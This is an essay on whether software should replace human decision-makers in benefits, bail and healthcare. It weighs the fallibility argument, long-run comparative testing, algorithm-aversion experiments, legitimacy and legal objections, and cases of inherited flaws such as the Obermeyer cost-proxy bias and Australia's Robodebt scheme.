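# Replacing human decision-makers with software: the fallibility argument and long-run comparative testing

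## What it means to replace a decision-maker with software

Automated decision-making is the use of software to make decisions that an official, a judge or a doctor would otherwise make, such as whether an applicant qualifies for a benefit or whether a defendant waits for trial at home or in jail. Some of the software applies written rules, like the income limits for a tax credit. Other software uses statistics from past cases to estimate how likely an outcome is in a new one. Agencies, courts and hospitals use both kinds, mostly to help the people who decide. Legal scholars have asked since at least the 1970s whether software could replace those people, and institutions have mostly decided against it. One common reason, known as the *fallibility argument*, is that software has flaws of its own and people will try to manipulate it. One answer to this argument is to test software against people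 over a long period.

### Levels of authority

Suppose a woman who can no longer work because of a back injury applies to a state agency for a disability benefit. She sends in her medical records and employment history. The agency's program checks them against the legal conditions for the benefit and classifies her as ineligible.

In *advisory use*, that finding is a recommendation and a caseworker decides. The caseworker may know that this clinic always sends its records late, wait a week for the missing scan, and grant the claim. Under *sole authority*, the refusal takes effect without anyone's approval. If the woman can appeal to a person, a reviewer examines the file afresh, and the program's mistake delays her benefit by some months and puts her through the work of appealing. She loses the benefit if she is too ill to appeal or never learns that she can. If she cannot appeal to a person,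 the refusal stands until somebody changes the program or the law.

A program meant only to advise can gradually gain sole authority in practice, as when a caseworker approves two hundred of its recommendations a day without opening the files. *Discrimination, artificial intelligence, and algorithmic decision-making* (2025) points out that a person who reviews a program's output may lack the time, context or skill to do more than "rubber stamp" it. Reviewers may also follow the program to limit their own responsibility, or because they trust a computer's advice too readily, a tendency psychologists call *automation bias*. Warnings may not correct this bias. *AI, Algorithms, and Awful Humans* (Solove and Matsumi, 2024) describes an experiment in which the warnings that Wisconsin's Supreme Court requires alongside COMPAS, a score that estimates a defendant's chance of reoffending, had no significant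 effect on participants' decisions.

### Predicting and deciding

A judge who sets bail has to estimate how likely the defendant is to miss court and decide how much risk of a missed hearing is acceptable, given that the alternative is to jail someone who has not been convicted. Statistical software can estimate the likelihood from records of earlier defendants. Deciding how much risk is acceptable requires a judgment about the relative weight of two harms, which cannot be derived from records, however many there are.

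The COMPAS case illustrates this division. A Wisconsin defendant named Loomis, sentenced to six years in prison, unsuccessfully challenged the use of a COMPAS score whose workings neither he nor the courts had seen. *Competing Algorithms* observes that such scores forecast reoffending but leave the judge to weigh the downsides of imprisonment against the crimes it might prevent. Newer AI systems can write a fluent comparison of the two, but that does not give them the standing to decide how much each should count. *Administrative Law's Fourth Settlement* (2026) warns of "values laundering", in which software settles a trade-off between values without human participation and the result looks like neutral calculation.

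Deciding whether to jail a defendant before trial requires a value judgment as well as a prediction. Let *p* be the probability that the defendant will miss court if released. Let *M* be the harm of releasing someone who then misses court, and *F* the harm of jailing someone who would have come. Jailing does less expected harm than releasing when (1 − *p*)*F* is smaller than *pM*, that is, when *p* is greater than *F*/(*F* + *M*). The software estimates *p*, but somebody has to choose *F* and *M*, which together set the threshold above which the court jails people.

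Suppose ten defendants have estimated risks of 5, 10, 15, 20, 30, 40, 55, 60, 70 and 85 percent, and the four at 30, 60, 70 and 85 percent would miss court. A *false positive* is a person the rule flags as someone who will miss court but who would have come. A *false negative* is a person the rule clears but who then misses court.

| View of the two harms | Jail above | People jailed | False positives | False negatives | Correct decisions |
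|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A missed hearing is three times as bad as a needless jailing | 25% | 6 | 2 | 0 | 8 |
| The two are equally bad | 50% | 4 | 1 | 1 | 8 |
| A needless jailing is twice as bad as a missed hearing | 67% | 2 | 0 | 2 | 8 |

All three rules use the same predictions and get eight cases out of ten right, but one jails three times as many people as another. A claim that a program is "80 percent accurate" therefore leaves out most of what a defendant would want to know. Which errors count as false positives and which as false negatives also depends on what the program looks for. If the benefits agency's program looks for claims that fail the conditions, a false positive means refusing someone who qualifies, and a false negative means paying someone who does not.

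*Man and machine* (2026), a review of research on AI and judging, describes one study in which the recommendations of the PSA, a pretrial risk score, produced more false positives for reoffending than judges did on their own. Following those recommendations would have made the use of cash bail harsher than the facts justified.

### The fallibility argument in steps

Gavet (2017), in *Rage against the machines*, an article for the World Economic Forum, made the case against "AI-powered government" in plain terms. Prediction from past data assumes that the past will repeat itself, so a program that sends police to neighbourhoods with high recorded crime raises the odds of further arrests there. Code complex enough to take over judicial powers would almost certainly contain bugs. Governments that have failed to keep hackers out of their own databases would probably fail to protect the code too,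 and might never find out that someone had tampered with it. The companies that write the code have interests of their own. Put in order, the argument goes like this:

1. Fallible people make the software, and they make it from records of fallible decisions. It will contain *inherited flaws*: errors that come from the data, from the designers, or from the translation of rules into code.
2. One program decides very many cases. A flaw repeats in every case that resembles the one where it first occurred, and a trick that fools the program once will pay again and again. That makes *manipulation* worth the effort, whether people change what the software sees or the software itself.
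3. Outsiders cannot easily see the flaws or the manipulation.
4. So no institution should trust software with its decisions unless the software has a long record of deciding well.

The fallibility argument supports comparing how often and how badly software and human decision-makers go wrong. People who use the argument often go further and conclude that software should never replace human decision-makers, but most of the premises also hold for people. Fallible teachers train judges on casebooks full of fallible decisions. Litigants flatter judges, shop for friendly courts and sometimes pay bribes. Nobody but the judge can see why the judge disbelieved a witness. If fallibility and corruptibility were enough to disqualify a decision-maker, human judges would be disqualified too.

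Scale is a real difference between software and human decision-makers. Imagine that the benefits agency has a hundred caseworkers who decide a thousand claims each per year and get 5 percent of them wrong, and that its program has the same error rate. Either way, 5,000 people a year get a wrong decision. But the caseworkers' errors are scattered, so an applicant with a rare illness may get a caseworker who has heard of it, and a second application may go to someone else. The program makes its errors on the same sort of applicant every time, and resubmitting the same papers produces the same answer. Corruption scales in a similar way, since a bribed caseworker can sell at most a thousand decisions a year, whereas wording that deceives the program works on all 100,000 claims. However, a repeated flaw leaves a pattern that an auditor can find, and one repair removes it everywhere, while no single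 repair can remove a bad habit spread across a hundred offices. Whether scale helps or hurts on balance probably depends on how hard anyone looks for such flaws.

### Flawed people against flawed machines

The best-known reply to the fallibility argument starts from the flaws of human decision-makers. Coglianese and Lai (2022), in *Algorithm v. Algorithm*, argue that government already runs on algorithms, both those of the human brain and the legislative, judicial and administrative procedures through which people decide together. Individuals forget, tire and carry racial prejudice. Groups fall into groupthink, and their members let others do the work. A shorter version for The Regulatory Review, *Digital Versus Human Algorithms*, adds the problem of limited capacity, citing a backlog of as many as 35 million tax returns that the US Internal Revenue Service was trying to clear by hiring up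 to 10,000 more people. In *A Framework for Governmental Use of Machine Learning*, a report for the body that advises US agencies on procedure, Coglianese wrote that the choice is not between algorithms and "a Platonic ideal".

Some evidence suggests that the term "human algorithm" can be taken literally. *Do Judges Behave Like Algorithms?* (2026) cites Dhami and Ayton (2001), who found that simple decision trees with only a few cues could accurately model UK bail decisions. If judges mostly use a few cues anyway, replacing them with software deprives defendants of less individual attention than one might suppose.

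Solove and Matsumi call this line of reasoning the "Awful Human Argument" and think it far too optimistic for decisions about people. They accept that human judgment is often bad, but argue that this doesn't show that machines are better. Humans and machines decide in different ways, so comparing them is comparing apples to oranges, "not rotten apples to fresh ones". Software favours whatever can be counted, and it repeats the same bias across many decisions, whereas human inconsistency dilutes it. People still shape the decision, because designers choose the goals, inputs and tests, but they are hidden, like the chess player inside the Mechanical Turk, a fraudulent automaton. Solove and Matsumi also doubt that "accuracy" means much here. Whether a defendant committed the crime has a correct answer, but how long the sentence should be does not. And a prediction of reoffending changes how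 the person is treated, which affects whether they reoffend.

Some of this goes too far, since anyone can check a prediction that a released defendant will appear in court against what happens. But the objection about sentencing seems right, and it limits what any comparative test can do. Evaluators can score software against people only where they can agree in advance on what counts as a mistake. Coglianese and Lai in effect concede this, because they want officials to confirm, before automating a task, that it has a goal they can state precisely and that relevant, current data exist. They disagree with Solove and Matsumi about how many public decisions meet those conditions. Coglianese and Lai expect a useful number to, while Solove and Matsumi suspect that officials will call a goal precise because a machine can pursue it, and drop the decision's other purposes.

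### Where the question came from

Researchers were comparing people with formulas long before computers were common. In 1928 the sociologist Ernest Burgess published a study of 3,000 men on parole in Illinois. He took 21 facts about each man, such as his age and type of offence, and counted how many were favourable. Only one of the 68 men with at least 16 favourable factors reoffended, compared with 19 of the 25 men with fewer than five. Prison psychiatrists also made predictions about the same population. According to *Comparative Efficiency of Informal (Subjective, Impressionistic) and Formal (Mechanical, Algorithmic) Prediction Procedures* (Grove and Meehl, 1996), they were slightly better than the tally at predicting success and markedly worse at predicting failure, and they left a sizable share of cases undecided. *The Actuary's Final Word on Algorithmic Decision Making* (Recht, 2025)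 gives a slightly different account, in which one psychiatrist matched the tally at predicting failure.

Paul Meehl, a psychologist at the University of Minnesota, used such studies in his 1954 book *Clinical versus Statistical Prediction* to ask a general question: whether an expert using judgment or a formula built on past rates predicts better, given the same data about a person and a short list of possible outcomes. In all of the about twenty studies he had, the formula did at least as well as the experts, though the experts often had more information. In a 1943 study, for instance, college counsellors predicted students' grades from test scores, school records, questionnaires and an interview. An equation with two variables, the aptitude score and the high-school record, matched the counsellors for women and beat them for men.

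Later reviews came out the same way. Grove and Meehl reported on 136 studies, of which 64 favoured the formula, 64 showed roughly equal accuracy and 8 favoured the experts. A method counted as better only if its lead was comparable to getting 60 percent of predictions right against 50 percent. The full report of that analysis, *Clinical versus mechanical prediction* (Grove, Zald and colleagues, 2000), put the formulas' average advantage at about 10 percent. A separate 2006 review covered 48 predictions. According to Recht, it favoured statistics in 52 percent of them, found the two methods about even in 38 percent and favoured the clinicians in 10 percent. Twenty-five years after Meehl's book, *The robust beauty of improper linear models in decision making* showed that even formulas that weight every factor equally beat expert intuition.

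Recht argues that this result is close to inevitable once everyone agrees to judge predictions by their average score. Suppose a hundred defendants have identical files and thirty of them will miss court. A forecaster who has only the file must give all of them the same probability *p*. The Brier score, a common measure, averages the squared gap between the forecast and what happened (1 for a miss, 0 for an appearance), so the penalty here is 0.3(1 − *p*)² + 0.7*p*². It is smallest when *p* is 0.3, the rate of misses among people with that file. The best strategy is therefore to count how often people with the same file miss court, which machines do well.

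A person can beat the rate only by knowing something that the file leaves out. In Meehl's example, a table shows that Professor Glotz goes to the cinema on 90 percent of Fridays, but a clinician knows that Glotz has a broken leg this Friday. Meehl granted that experts notice such things, but he wanted someone to count how often they were right when they overrode the table.

The Meehl studies address only part of the fallibility argument. They are strong evidence that human judgment can be beaten on narrow questions of prediction, but they provide little evidence about manipulation. Burgess based his tally on the files of men already paroled, so none of them could have changed their answers to suit it.

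*Can/Should Computers Replace Judges?* (D'Amato, 1977) extended the idea from prediction to judging. D'Amato, a law professor, imagined a computer that held a jurisdiction's past cases and used regression to measure how closely the facts of a new case resembled those of cases plaintiffs had won. A positive number would mean that the plaintiff won, a negative number that the defendant won, and a number near zero that the case was close. Juries would still find the facts. He proposed starting with procedure, jurisdiction and choice of law (the question of which state's law governs a dispute), where litigation is expensive and a mistake does limited harm, and he thought criminal cases the worst place to begin. A higher court could review every result between −0.05 and 0.05, so in the terms used above, the computer would have sole authority with human review of close cases.

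D'Amato listed drawbacks, including a freezing of the common law and a sense of dehumanisation, but he was confident, contrary to the fallibility argument, that computers, "unless programmed to be biased, will have no bias". Yet the computer in his design learns from judges' rulings, so if those judges favoured insurers, the data will contain that bias without anyone programming it in. He did see a related problem, and wanted researchers to leave out the parties' names in case the computer found a link between the number of letters in a name and winning.

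### The proposal

D'Amato also considered whether a computer could do a psychotherapist's work. He wrote that the only way to find out was to compare the lives of people who had used the computer, people who had seen a human therapist, and people who had received no help. Volokh's *Chief Justice Robots* (2019) instead proposes evaluating AI judges by how persuasive their opinions are. But direct comparison has support on both sides of the argument. Gavet, though sceptical, asked governments to test any AI-informed law against a traditional human approach before passing it, and The Regulatory Review essay called for officials to compare digital and human processes.

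The full proposal is a *comparative test* that runs for years. Software and people decide the same kind of case, and evaluators judge both by the same measure, chosen beforehand. The software starts with no power over anyone and gains authority, in steps, only if its record is better than that of the people it would replace. Institutions may still refuse to give it authority for reasons unrelated to error, such as a belief that a person facing judgment is owed a human judge. The test is long in order to address the fallibility argument in particular, because rare flaws appear only over many cases, formulas lose accuracy as the population changes, and people who want to cheat a program need time to learn how.

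## Sorting the reasons institutions refuse

Institutions have many reasons for keeping human decision-makers, and a comparative test is relevant to only some of them. The reasons can be sorted by whether they would still hold if the software did better in the test. Suppose the benefits agency ran its program beside its caseworkers for five years and the program made half as many mistakes. A manager who had refused because the program might be inaccurate would have no reason left, but a lawyer who had refused because a statute requires a human decision would still have one, as would a union representative defending the caseworkers' jobs.

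### Accuracy, bias and security

A test can settle doubts about accuracy wherever people agree on what counts as a mistake. It can also settle many doubts about bias, since evaluators can count the errors that software and people make about each group. *The Challenges of Artificial Judicial Decision-Making for Liberal Democracy* describes work by Kleinberg and colleagues on New York bail cases. In one of their simulations, software would have jailed 40.8 percent fewer African Americans than the judges did, with the same level of missed hearings and re-arrests. Evaluators who measured only the software's racial disparities would have missed this reduction.

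Doubts about security are harder to settle. Applicants gain nothing by deceiving a program whose decisions have no effect, so a clean record under those conditions is weak evidence that it can resist manipulation. The evidence improves once the program has some authority, because people then have a reason to cheat.

Even a clear result may fail to persuade anyone, because people don't react to a program's mistakes as they react to a person's.

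### Reactions to software that makes mistakes

Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2015), in *Algorithm Aversion*, ran five experiments with 2,367 participants in total. In one, 361 people at a university laboratory acted as admissions officers and forecast how well past business students had done relative to their classmates, using eight facts about each student, such as test scores and essay quality. A statistical model built on the same kind of data also made forecasts. Some participants first went through 15 practice cases, in which they saw the model's errors, their own errors, or both. A control group skipped the practice. Everyone then chose whether the model's forecasts or their own would determine a bonus of up to $10. Choosing the model would have earned them more on average ($1.78 against $1.38), but participants who had seen its errors were less likely to choose it than those who had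 not.

The same thing happened when the model's advantage was much larger. In two experiments the task was to rank US states by their number of departing airline passengers, and the human forecasters' average error was 90 to 97 percent greater than the model's. Across all five experiments, 741 people saw both the model and a human make forecasts, and 610 of them saw the model do better. Yet those 741 were among the participants least likely to choose the model. In all four experiments that varied what people saw, watching the model lowered confidence in it, but watching a person make larger errors lowered confidence in that person in only one.

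The effect has limits. In the smaller airline experiment, the drop among people who had seen the model win was too small to distinguish from chance. In the larger one, most participants who thought the model was more likely than they were to get a state exactly right chose it, whether they had seen it perform (55 percent) or not (63 percent).

Unrealistic expectations may explain part of this. Participants in the larger airline experiment who had seen no forecasts expected the model to place 30 of the 50 states exactly right, but it placed 6. They expected a human forecaster to place 17, but the human placed about 2. Dietvorst's *People Reject (Superior) Algorithms Because They Compare Them to Counter-Normative Reference Points* (2016) proposes that people use their existing method by default and then consider whether to switch. According to a summary by Chicago Booth, the business school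 where Dietvorst works, they decide by asking whether the algorithm would reach some performance target, when they should ask whether it would do better than human judgment. In one study, participants who believed the algorithm would beat them kept their own forecasts after learning that it usually missed their target.

An agency can easily make the same mistake. If it requires an error rate of at most 1 percent, it will reject a program that errs 3 percent of the time and leave the decisions to caseworkers who err 5 percent of the time.

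*People Reject Algorithms in Uncertain Decision Domains*, a related series of nine experiments with 4,820 participants, found that people choose the method they think is more likely to give a near-perfect answer. One forecaster might always be off by 5 points, while another is exactly right a quarter of the time and off by 12 points otherwise. The second has a larger average error, 9 points. People may still prefer the second if they care much more about the difference between no error and a small one than about the difference between a medium error and a large one. This preference was strongest where outcomes are hard to predict, as they are in much of what courts and hospitals decide.

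### The opposite finding

Other experiments have found that people trust algorithms more than they trust other people. Logg, Minson and Moore (2019), in *Algorithm appreciation*, asked 202 people to guess a man's weight from a photograph, gave them advice, and let them guess again. Everyone received the same advice, 163 pounds, which was one pound off. Half of them read that it came from an algorithm and half that it was the average guess of earlier participants. The measure was the *weight on advice*:

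(second guess − first guess) / (advice − first guess)

Someone who guesses 150, hears 163 and moves to 156 has gone 6/13 of the way to the advice, a weight on advice of about 0.46. The average weight was 0.45 when the advice was labeled as coming from an algorithm and 0.30 when it was labeled as coming from a person. The gap was similar when people predicted the chart positions of songs (0.37 against 0.21) and whether one stranger would find another attractive (0.38 against 0.26). But 119 researchers, mostly recruited from a scholarly society for the study of judgment, predicted that people in the attraction experiment would give more weight to the advice labeled as human.

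The two sets of findings are more compatible than the papers' titles suggest. Participants in the *Algorithm appreciation* experiments saw no record of the algorithm's errors. When Logg and colleagues reused the airline task, again without such a record, 88 percent of participants preferred the algorithm's estimate to another person's, and 66 percent preferred it to their own. People seem willing to trust software they have not seen fail, but a long test will certainly show them failures.

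The meta-analysis *AI aversion or appreciation?* (Qin, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) pooled 442 results from 163 studies with 82,078 participants. People modestly preferred AI, by about a quarter of a standard deviation (*d* = 0.27), when they thought it was more capable than humans and that the decision did not need tailoring to the individual. When either condition was not met, they preferred humans by half a standard deviation (*d* = −0.50). A comparative test can change people's beliefs about capability, but it probably does much less to change the belief that a criminal sentence or a disability claim calls for individual attention. Some aversion would therefore likely remain even if the software clearly outperformed humans.

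Survey results on public decisions are mixed. Kaiser, Sunstein and Reisch (2025), in *On Preferring People to Algorithms*, put ten scenarios, most of them involving serious risks, to representative samples in six countries, and a strong majority in every country preferred a human decision-maker. People also tend to prefer human decision-makers for sharing out scarce resources, even though they consider AI more impartial, but the preference reverses when they are reminded of possible human bias. Johnson and Zhang (2025), in *Predictive Algorithms and Perceptions of Fairness*, asked American parents how schools should share out scarce tutoring. The parents saw an algorithm as fairer than administrative rules, petitions from families, professional judgment and especially lotteries. An institution therefore cannot infer from a general dislike of algorithms that the public will reject a particular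 program.

### From individuals to institutions

In most of these experiments, one person makes a private choice with a dollar or two at stake. A court or an agency decides through managers, lawyers and elected officials, who must defend the decision afterwards and have often never seen a comparison of how software and staff perform. The experiments therefore do not show that any particular institution refused software out of bias. Sunstein and Gaffe (2024), in *An Anatomy of Algorithm Aversion*, point out that preferring people is clearly a mistake only when the software performs better. The preference is correct when people perform better, and may or may not be a mistake when nobody knows which performs better. An institution that has never measured its own staff's errors does not know, and needs a comparative test to find out.

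Some of the findings seem likely to carry over. People resist software more when it would replace their own judgment. Logg and colleagues showed this within a single experiment, in the gap between 88 and 66 percent, and Dietvorst and colleagues saw a similar gap between two of their experiments. Logg's team also compared 301 members of the public with 70 US national security professionals, mostly government employees or contractors, who were the participants most like officials. The professionals gave little weight to advice from any source, and their forecasts were less accurate than those of members of the public who had received the same advice from an algorithm. The professionals were a small group of volunteers, but the result suggests that an institution's own experts may be the hardest people to persuade with a good record.

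Control matters too. Dietvorst's dissertation, also called *Algorithm Aversion* (2016), found that people were considerably more willing to use an imperfect algorithm if they could adjust its forecasts, even slightly. This may be partly why institutions that refuse to give software sole authority accept it as an adviser.

A public list of the software's mistakes could therefore reduce support for it even as it outperforms people in a test. Publishing the human errors too is fairer, but participants who saw both records in the 2015 experiments still turned away from the model. It is safer for the institution to commit, before any results arrive, to the margin of victory that would change its policy. *People's Performance Goals Shape Their Use of Predictive Algorithms* (Dietvorst, 2024) gives some reason for optimism. This working paper assumes that people decide whether to use an algorithm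 mainly by how well they expect it to perform. If so, results should matter, as long as people compare them with the right benchmark.

### The legitimacy objection

A person can accept that software makes fewer mistakes and still object to letting it decide. The philosopher John Danaher makes this objection in *The Threat of Algocracy* (2016), where *algocracy* means a system of government in which algorithms structure and constrain public decisions. He argues that because public decisions coerce people, people should be able to take part in the procedures that produce them and understand how those procedures work. Software that relies on patterns too complex for anyone to follow may improve the decisions while preventing people from participating in the procedures or understanding them.

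Danaher built on David Estlund's case against *epistocracy*, or rule by those who know best. Estlund's answer to an expert who claims power because they know more is "You might be correct, but what makes you boss?" A five-year record of fewer errors shows that a program is correct more often, which Estlund already allows for. A caseworker who refuses the claim of the woman with the back injury can tell her why, and answers to a manager, who answers to a minister, who answers to voters. If the program refuses her because of a statistical pattern that nobody can put into words, no one in that chain can tell her what to dispute.

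The objection takes an additional form for courts, because judges restrain the rest of the government. *The Challenges of Artificial Judicial Decision-Making for Liberal Democracy* considers a future system that matches human judges at everything they do. Such a system would still have a weaker claim to democratic legitimacy, so the public would be less willing to let it use discretion, and legislatures would respond by writing more specific rules. Voters who disliked a ruling would also blame the legislature for the law or for choosing the system, which would put even legislators who value independent courts under pressure to narrow its discretion. Power would move from the courts to the legislature, and minorities who rely on courts for protection against a hostile majority would lose some of that protection.

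The article contrasts this with an argument by Michaels, who worries that a court without human judges would also lose its community of lawyers and law professors, and that abuses of power would then go unnoticed. The article replies that public attention could shift from sensational cases to the laws themselves, which might be an improvement. That reply is weaker than the concern about discretion. A government that wants different rulings from human judges usually has to wait for vacancies or remove judges in public view. With software, it might only need to change one system, and specialists who read the rulings would be among the few people able to notice.

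Defenders of software answer that human decisions wrong people too. The European Convention on Human Rights guarantees a hearing within a reasonable time, and a claimant who waits two years for a disability benefit has suffered an injustice even if an accountable person eventually grants it. Two defendants with the same record who receive different treatment from different judges also have a complaint. Human reasons are not always informative either. The same article observes that a judge's written explanation may rationalise a decision made on other grounds, and that many laypeople cannot follow it. Software can offer what the article calls *transparency of options*. Officials can run the program at different settings and show the public how many more people they would jail for a given reduction in crime, so that voters can debate the choice.

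These replies make a strong case against delay and inconsistency, and they make it hard to defend every human decision merely because a human made it, but they don't fully answer the objection. A judge's reasons, even when they are rationalisations, give an appeal court something to overturn and commit the judge to treating the next case the same way. A voter who can see the trade-off behind a bail policy still cannot find out why the program jailed a particular neighbour. The objection is probably strongest for courts and other bodies that exercise discretion over people's liberty, and weakest for decisions under a clear rule with a quick appeal to a person, such as whether an income falls below a limit.

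Some objections to using software are really objections to the decision itself. AI as Normal Technology's *Does the UK's liver transplant matching algorithm systematically exclude younger patients?* asks whether it is right to jail defendants at all based on a prediction of what they might do. If that is wrong, it is also wrong when a judge makes the prediction, so comparing the judge with the software cannot settle the question. Allocating donated livers is different, because someone must choose quickly among thousands of deserving patients.

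### Laws that require a human decision

Some institutions refuse because the law requires them to. The best-known restriction is Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the European Union's main privacy law. It gives people the right not to be subject to a decision that is based solely on automated processing and has legal or similarly significant effects on them. The right does not apply if the decision is necessary for a contract with the person, if EU or national law authorises it and provides safeguards, or if the person has explicitly consented. Under the contract and consent exceptions, the person can still demand human intervention and contest the decision. Tighter conditions apply to decisions that use health records or other sensitive data, as the disability claim would.

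The EU's Court of Justice treats Article 22 as a prohibition, so it applies even if nobody complains. In a 2023 judgment about SCHUFA, a German credit-scoring company, the court held that producing a score is itself an automated decision when a lender draws strongly on that score. The ruling makes it harder for institutions to avoid Article 22 by calling their software advisory while staff approve whatever it recommends.

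In November 2025 the European Commission proposed, as part of its Digital Omnibus package, rewording Article 22 as a list of the circumstances that permit solely automated decisions. The amendment would also make clear that a company can rely on the contract exception even if a person could have made the decision. It needs the approval of the European Parliament and the member states' governments to take effect. The United Kingdom has gone further with its Data (Use and Access) Act 2025, which replaces the inherited EU rule with a general permission for automated decisions, subject to safeguards that include human intervention on request. The Act keeps strict limits on decisions that use sensitive data.

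Other laws are narrower. Germany's Administrative Procedure Act allows a fully automated decision only if a legal provision permits it and the decision involves no discretion. French courts may not base a decision that assesses someone's conduct on automated processing that evaluates the person's personality. The EU's AI Act of 2024 classes software as high-risk if it helps judges interpret the law or if public authorities use it to assess eligibility for benefits, and requires that people be able to oversee it. Its preamble adds that in the courts the final decision "must remain a human-driven activity". The United States has no general federal equivalent of Article 22, but some states restrict particular decisions. In California, for example, only a licensed physician or another qualified professional may deny insured care as medically unnecessary.

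None of these restrictions lapses when software reaches a certain error rate, so they still apply after it wins a test. A legislature can lift them, and test results are among the best evidence it could have for that decision. Article 22 allows national law to authorise automated decisions if that law protects the people affected.

### Jobs and discretion

An institution's staff also have interests of their own. A program that decides 100,000 claims a year threatens the jobs of the hundred caseworkers who decide them now. It also takes away discretion, which officials may value for its own sake or because it lets them help people whom the rules treat badly. Conversable Economist, an economics blog, quotes Cass Sunstein's argument that a person who enjoys making decisions, or likes the responsibility, can rationally refuse a better algorithm. That is a reasonable argument for someone choosing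 their own investments, but a poor one for an official, whose mistakes harm the applicant.

Self-interest is hard to identify from outside, because few people admit to it and self-interested people often have good arguments. When Utah's medical board opposed a state trial of software that renews prescriptions, its members belonged to the profession that stood to lose work, but they also knew a lot about what can go wrong with a prescription. A fair response is to judge the argument regardless of motive, and to ask objectors before a trial what result would change their minds. If they cannot name one, their objection is not about performance, and the institution should deal with it through bargaining, retraining or law. Self-interest can also lead people to favor the software. An agency with a large backlog and a shrinking budget may want it to win, and managers may welcome a program they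 can blame for unpopular refusals.

The table sorts the main reasons for refusing by whether a comparative test could settle them.

| Reason for refusing | Could a test settle it? | What the answer depends on |
|---|---|---|
| The software makes too many mistakes | Yes | Agreement beforehand on what counts as a mistake |
| It is biased against some groups | Mostly | Error rates by group for both software and people, and a choice about which disparities matter most |
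| People will manipulate it | Partly | Whether anyone had a reason to cheat during the test |
| It cannot treat people as individuals | Partly | A test can show whether individual attention improves decisions, but not whether people are owed it |
| The public will not accept it | Partly | Whether people compare the software with human performance or with perfection |
| The law requires a human decision | No | A change in the law, which test results could support |
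| An accountable person must decide | No | A moral and political judgment about the kind of decision |
| Courts would lose their independence | No | Constitutional limits on who controls the software |
| Nobody should lose their liberty on a prediction | No | A judgment about the practice itself, whoever makes the prediction |
| Staff would lose jobs or discretion | No | Negotiation with the staff, or a decision to override them |

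## Checking for flaws the software inherits

Software tends to inherit flaws in a few known ways, so they are easier to look for than the fallibility argument implies. Designers may train a program to predict the wrong thing, or programmers may misread the law. An agency may also act on a program's findings before anyone has checked them, or treat its records as proof. All of these have happened on a large scale, and in each case a fairly simple check would probably have exposed the problem. An institution should run such checks before it starts a comparative test, because the test could take years to reveal an error as basic as dividing by the wrong number.

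### Predicting the wrong thing

Many US health systems give extra help, such as dedicated nurses and additional appointments, to patients with complex illnesses. Places are limited, so commercial software scores patients to find those who need help most. By industry estimates, such tools score about 200 million people a year. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) examined one widely used tool with the records of 6,079 Black and 43,539 White patients at a large academic hospital.

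Health has no single measure, so the designers had trained the software to predict each patient's medical costs in the following year, since sicker people usually cost more. But Black patients cost an average of $1,801 less per year than White patients with the same number of chronic illnesses, probably in part because they had worse access to care. The software therefore scored them as healthier than they were. The hospital automatically selected patients in the top 3 percent of scores, and at that threshold Black patients had an average of 4.8 chronic conditions and White patients 3.8. When the researchers simulated a selection that treated equally sick patients alike, the Black share of the selected group rose from 17.7 to 46.5 percent.

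Two obvious checks would have missed the flaw. Race was not among the software's inputs, because the designers had left it out, so looking for it there would not have helped. Evaluators who compared predicted costs with actual costs would have found the software about equally accurate for both groups. The bias appeared only when Obermeyer and colleagues compared the scores with something the software had not been trained to predict, such as the number of chronic conditions or blood test results. Other institutions can do the same by checking whether people from different groups with the same score are equally in need.

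Advisory use was a weak safeguard in this case, because doctors corrected little of the bias. Patients with scores in the top 45 percent went to their own doctors, who could recommend them for the program. Black patients made up 19.2 percent of those who enrolled. Picking patients at random from each band of scores would have given 18.3 percent, and picking the sickest in each band would have given 26.9 percent.

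The same mistake can spoil a comparative test. If evaluators had judged the software and the doctors by how well they identified expensive patients, the software could have scored higher because of its flaw. Judging software by its agreement with past human decisions can mislead evaluators in a similar way.

### Mistranslating the law

Software that applies written rules may need no training data, but someone has to turn the rules into code. Australia's Robodebt scheme shows how much damage one wrong rule can do. The government began it in 2015 to recover benefits from people who had under-reported their earnings. According to the National Anti-Corruption Commission's *Operation Myrtleford* (2026), a report on the conduct of six people involved, the software divided a person's annual income from tax records evenly over the year's 26 fortnights, then compared the average with what the person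 had reported for each fortnight on benefits. If the average was higher, the person had to show that they had not under-reported, and if they did not, the agency demanded money back.

Suppose a student receives benefits for the first 13 fortnights of the tax year and truthfully reports no earnings. She then finds a job that pays A$26,000 over the remaining 13. The software averages her earnings over the whole year, at A$1,000 a fortnight, and so counts A$13,000 as unreported earnings from her time on benefits. Australian benefits depend on what a person earns in each fortnight, so she owes nothing.

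Peter Whiteford, a professor of public policy, pointed out in Austaxpolicy that the assumption of steady earnings was especially unlikely to hold for students, because the academic year and the tax year do not coincide. He had warned about averaging in 2017 and, according to ANU Reporter's *income averaging key source of mistaken robodebt debts*, thought at the time that "they can't possibly have done that".

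*Accountability and justice*, a report calling for a public inquiry, estimated that the government raised A$1.73 billion in illegitimate debts against about 433,000 people and demanded almost A$752 million from about 381,000 of them. A later statement by the Prime Minister of Australia, *Final report of the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme*, put the number of victims at more than 500,000.

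A simple check would have been to take a few hundred people whose payslips were available, calculate their debts from the payslips and from the average, and compare the results. Another was to ask a lawyer whether the code followed the statute. Officials got legal advice in 2014 that averaging might not be consistent with the law. The proposal to Cabinet ministers mentioned neither the averaging nor the legal problem, and the scheme went ahead. The National Anti-Corruption Commission found that one official had intentionally misled colleagues who were preparing the proposal, and that another had intentionally misled the Commonwealth Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about government, in 2017. The Ombudsman concluded that year that the scheme complied with the law. The scheme continued until shortly after the government's Solicitor-General advised in September 2019 that aspects of the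 averaging did not comply with the law.

Robodebt was therefore more than a programming error. It also shows that outside reviewers who rely on the agency for their documents can approve a faulty system. Reviewers need to be able to pick their own cases and work out the right answers themselves.

Programmers also misread laws when no deception is involved. In *Code-ifying the Law*, Escher, Bilik and colleagues (2024) asked 15 teams to turn part of the US Bankruptcy Code into a program that advises people on whether bankruptcy could cancel their debts. Nine teams consisted of one or two student computer scientists with web programming experience, and the other six paired a computer scientist with a senior law student. The excerpt covered debts from fraud, family support such as child support, and student loans, which a person can have in any combination.

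Only two of the 15 tools advised users correctly about every kind of debt they had. One came from a team with a law student and one from a team without. Several teams thought the law let people escape fraud debts by enrolling in school. Others thought that anyone who had ever paid child support was ineligible for bankruptcy, so their tools skipped the questions about other debts for those users. Law students often understood the excerpt but failed to convey it. They handed over incomplete flowcharts, and in half of the mixed teams they took no part in testing.

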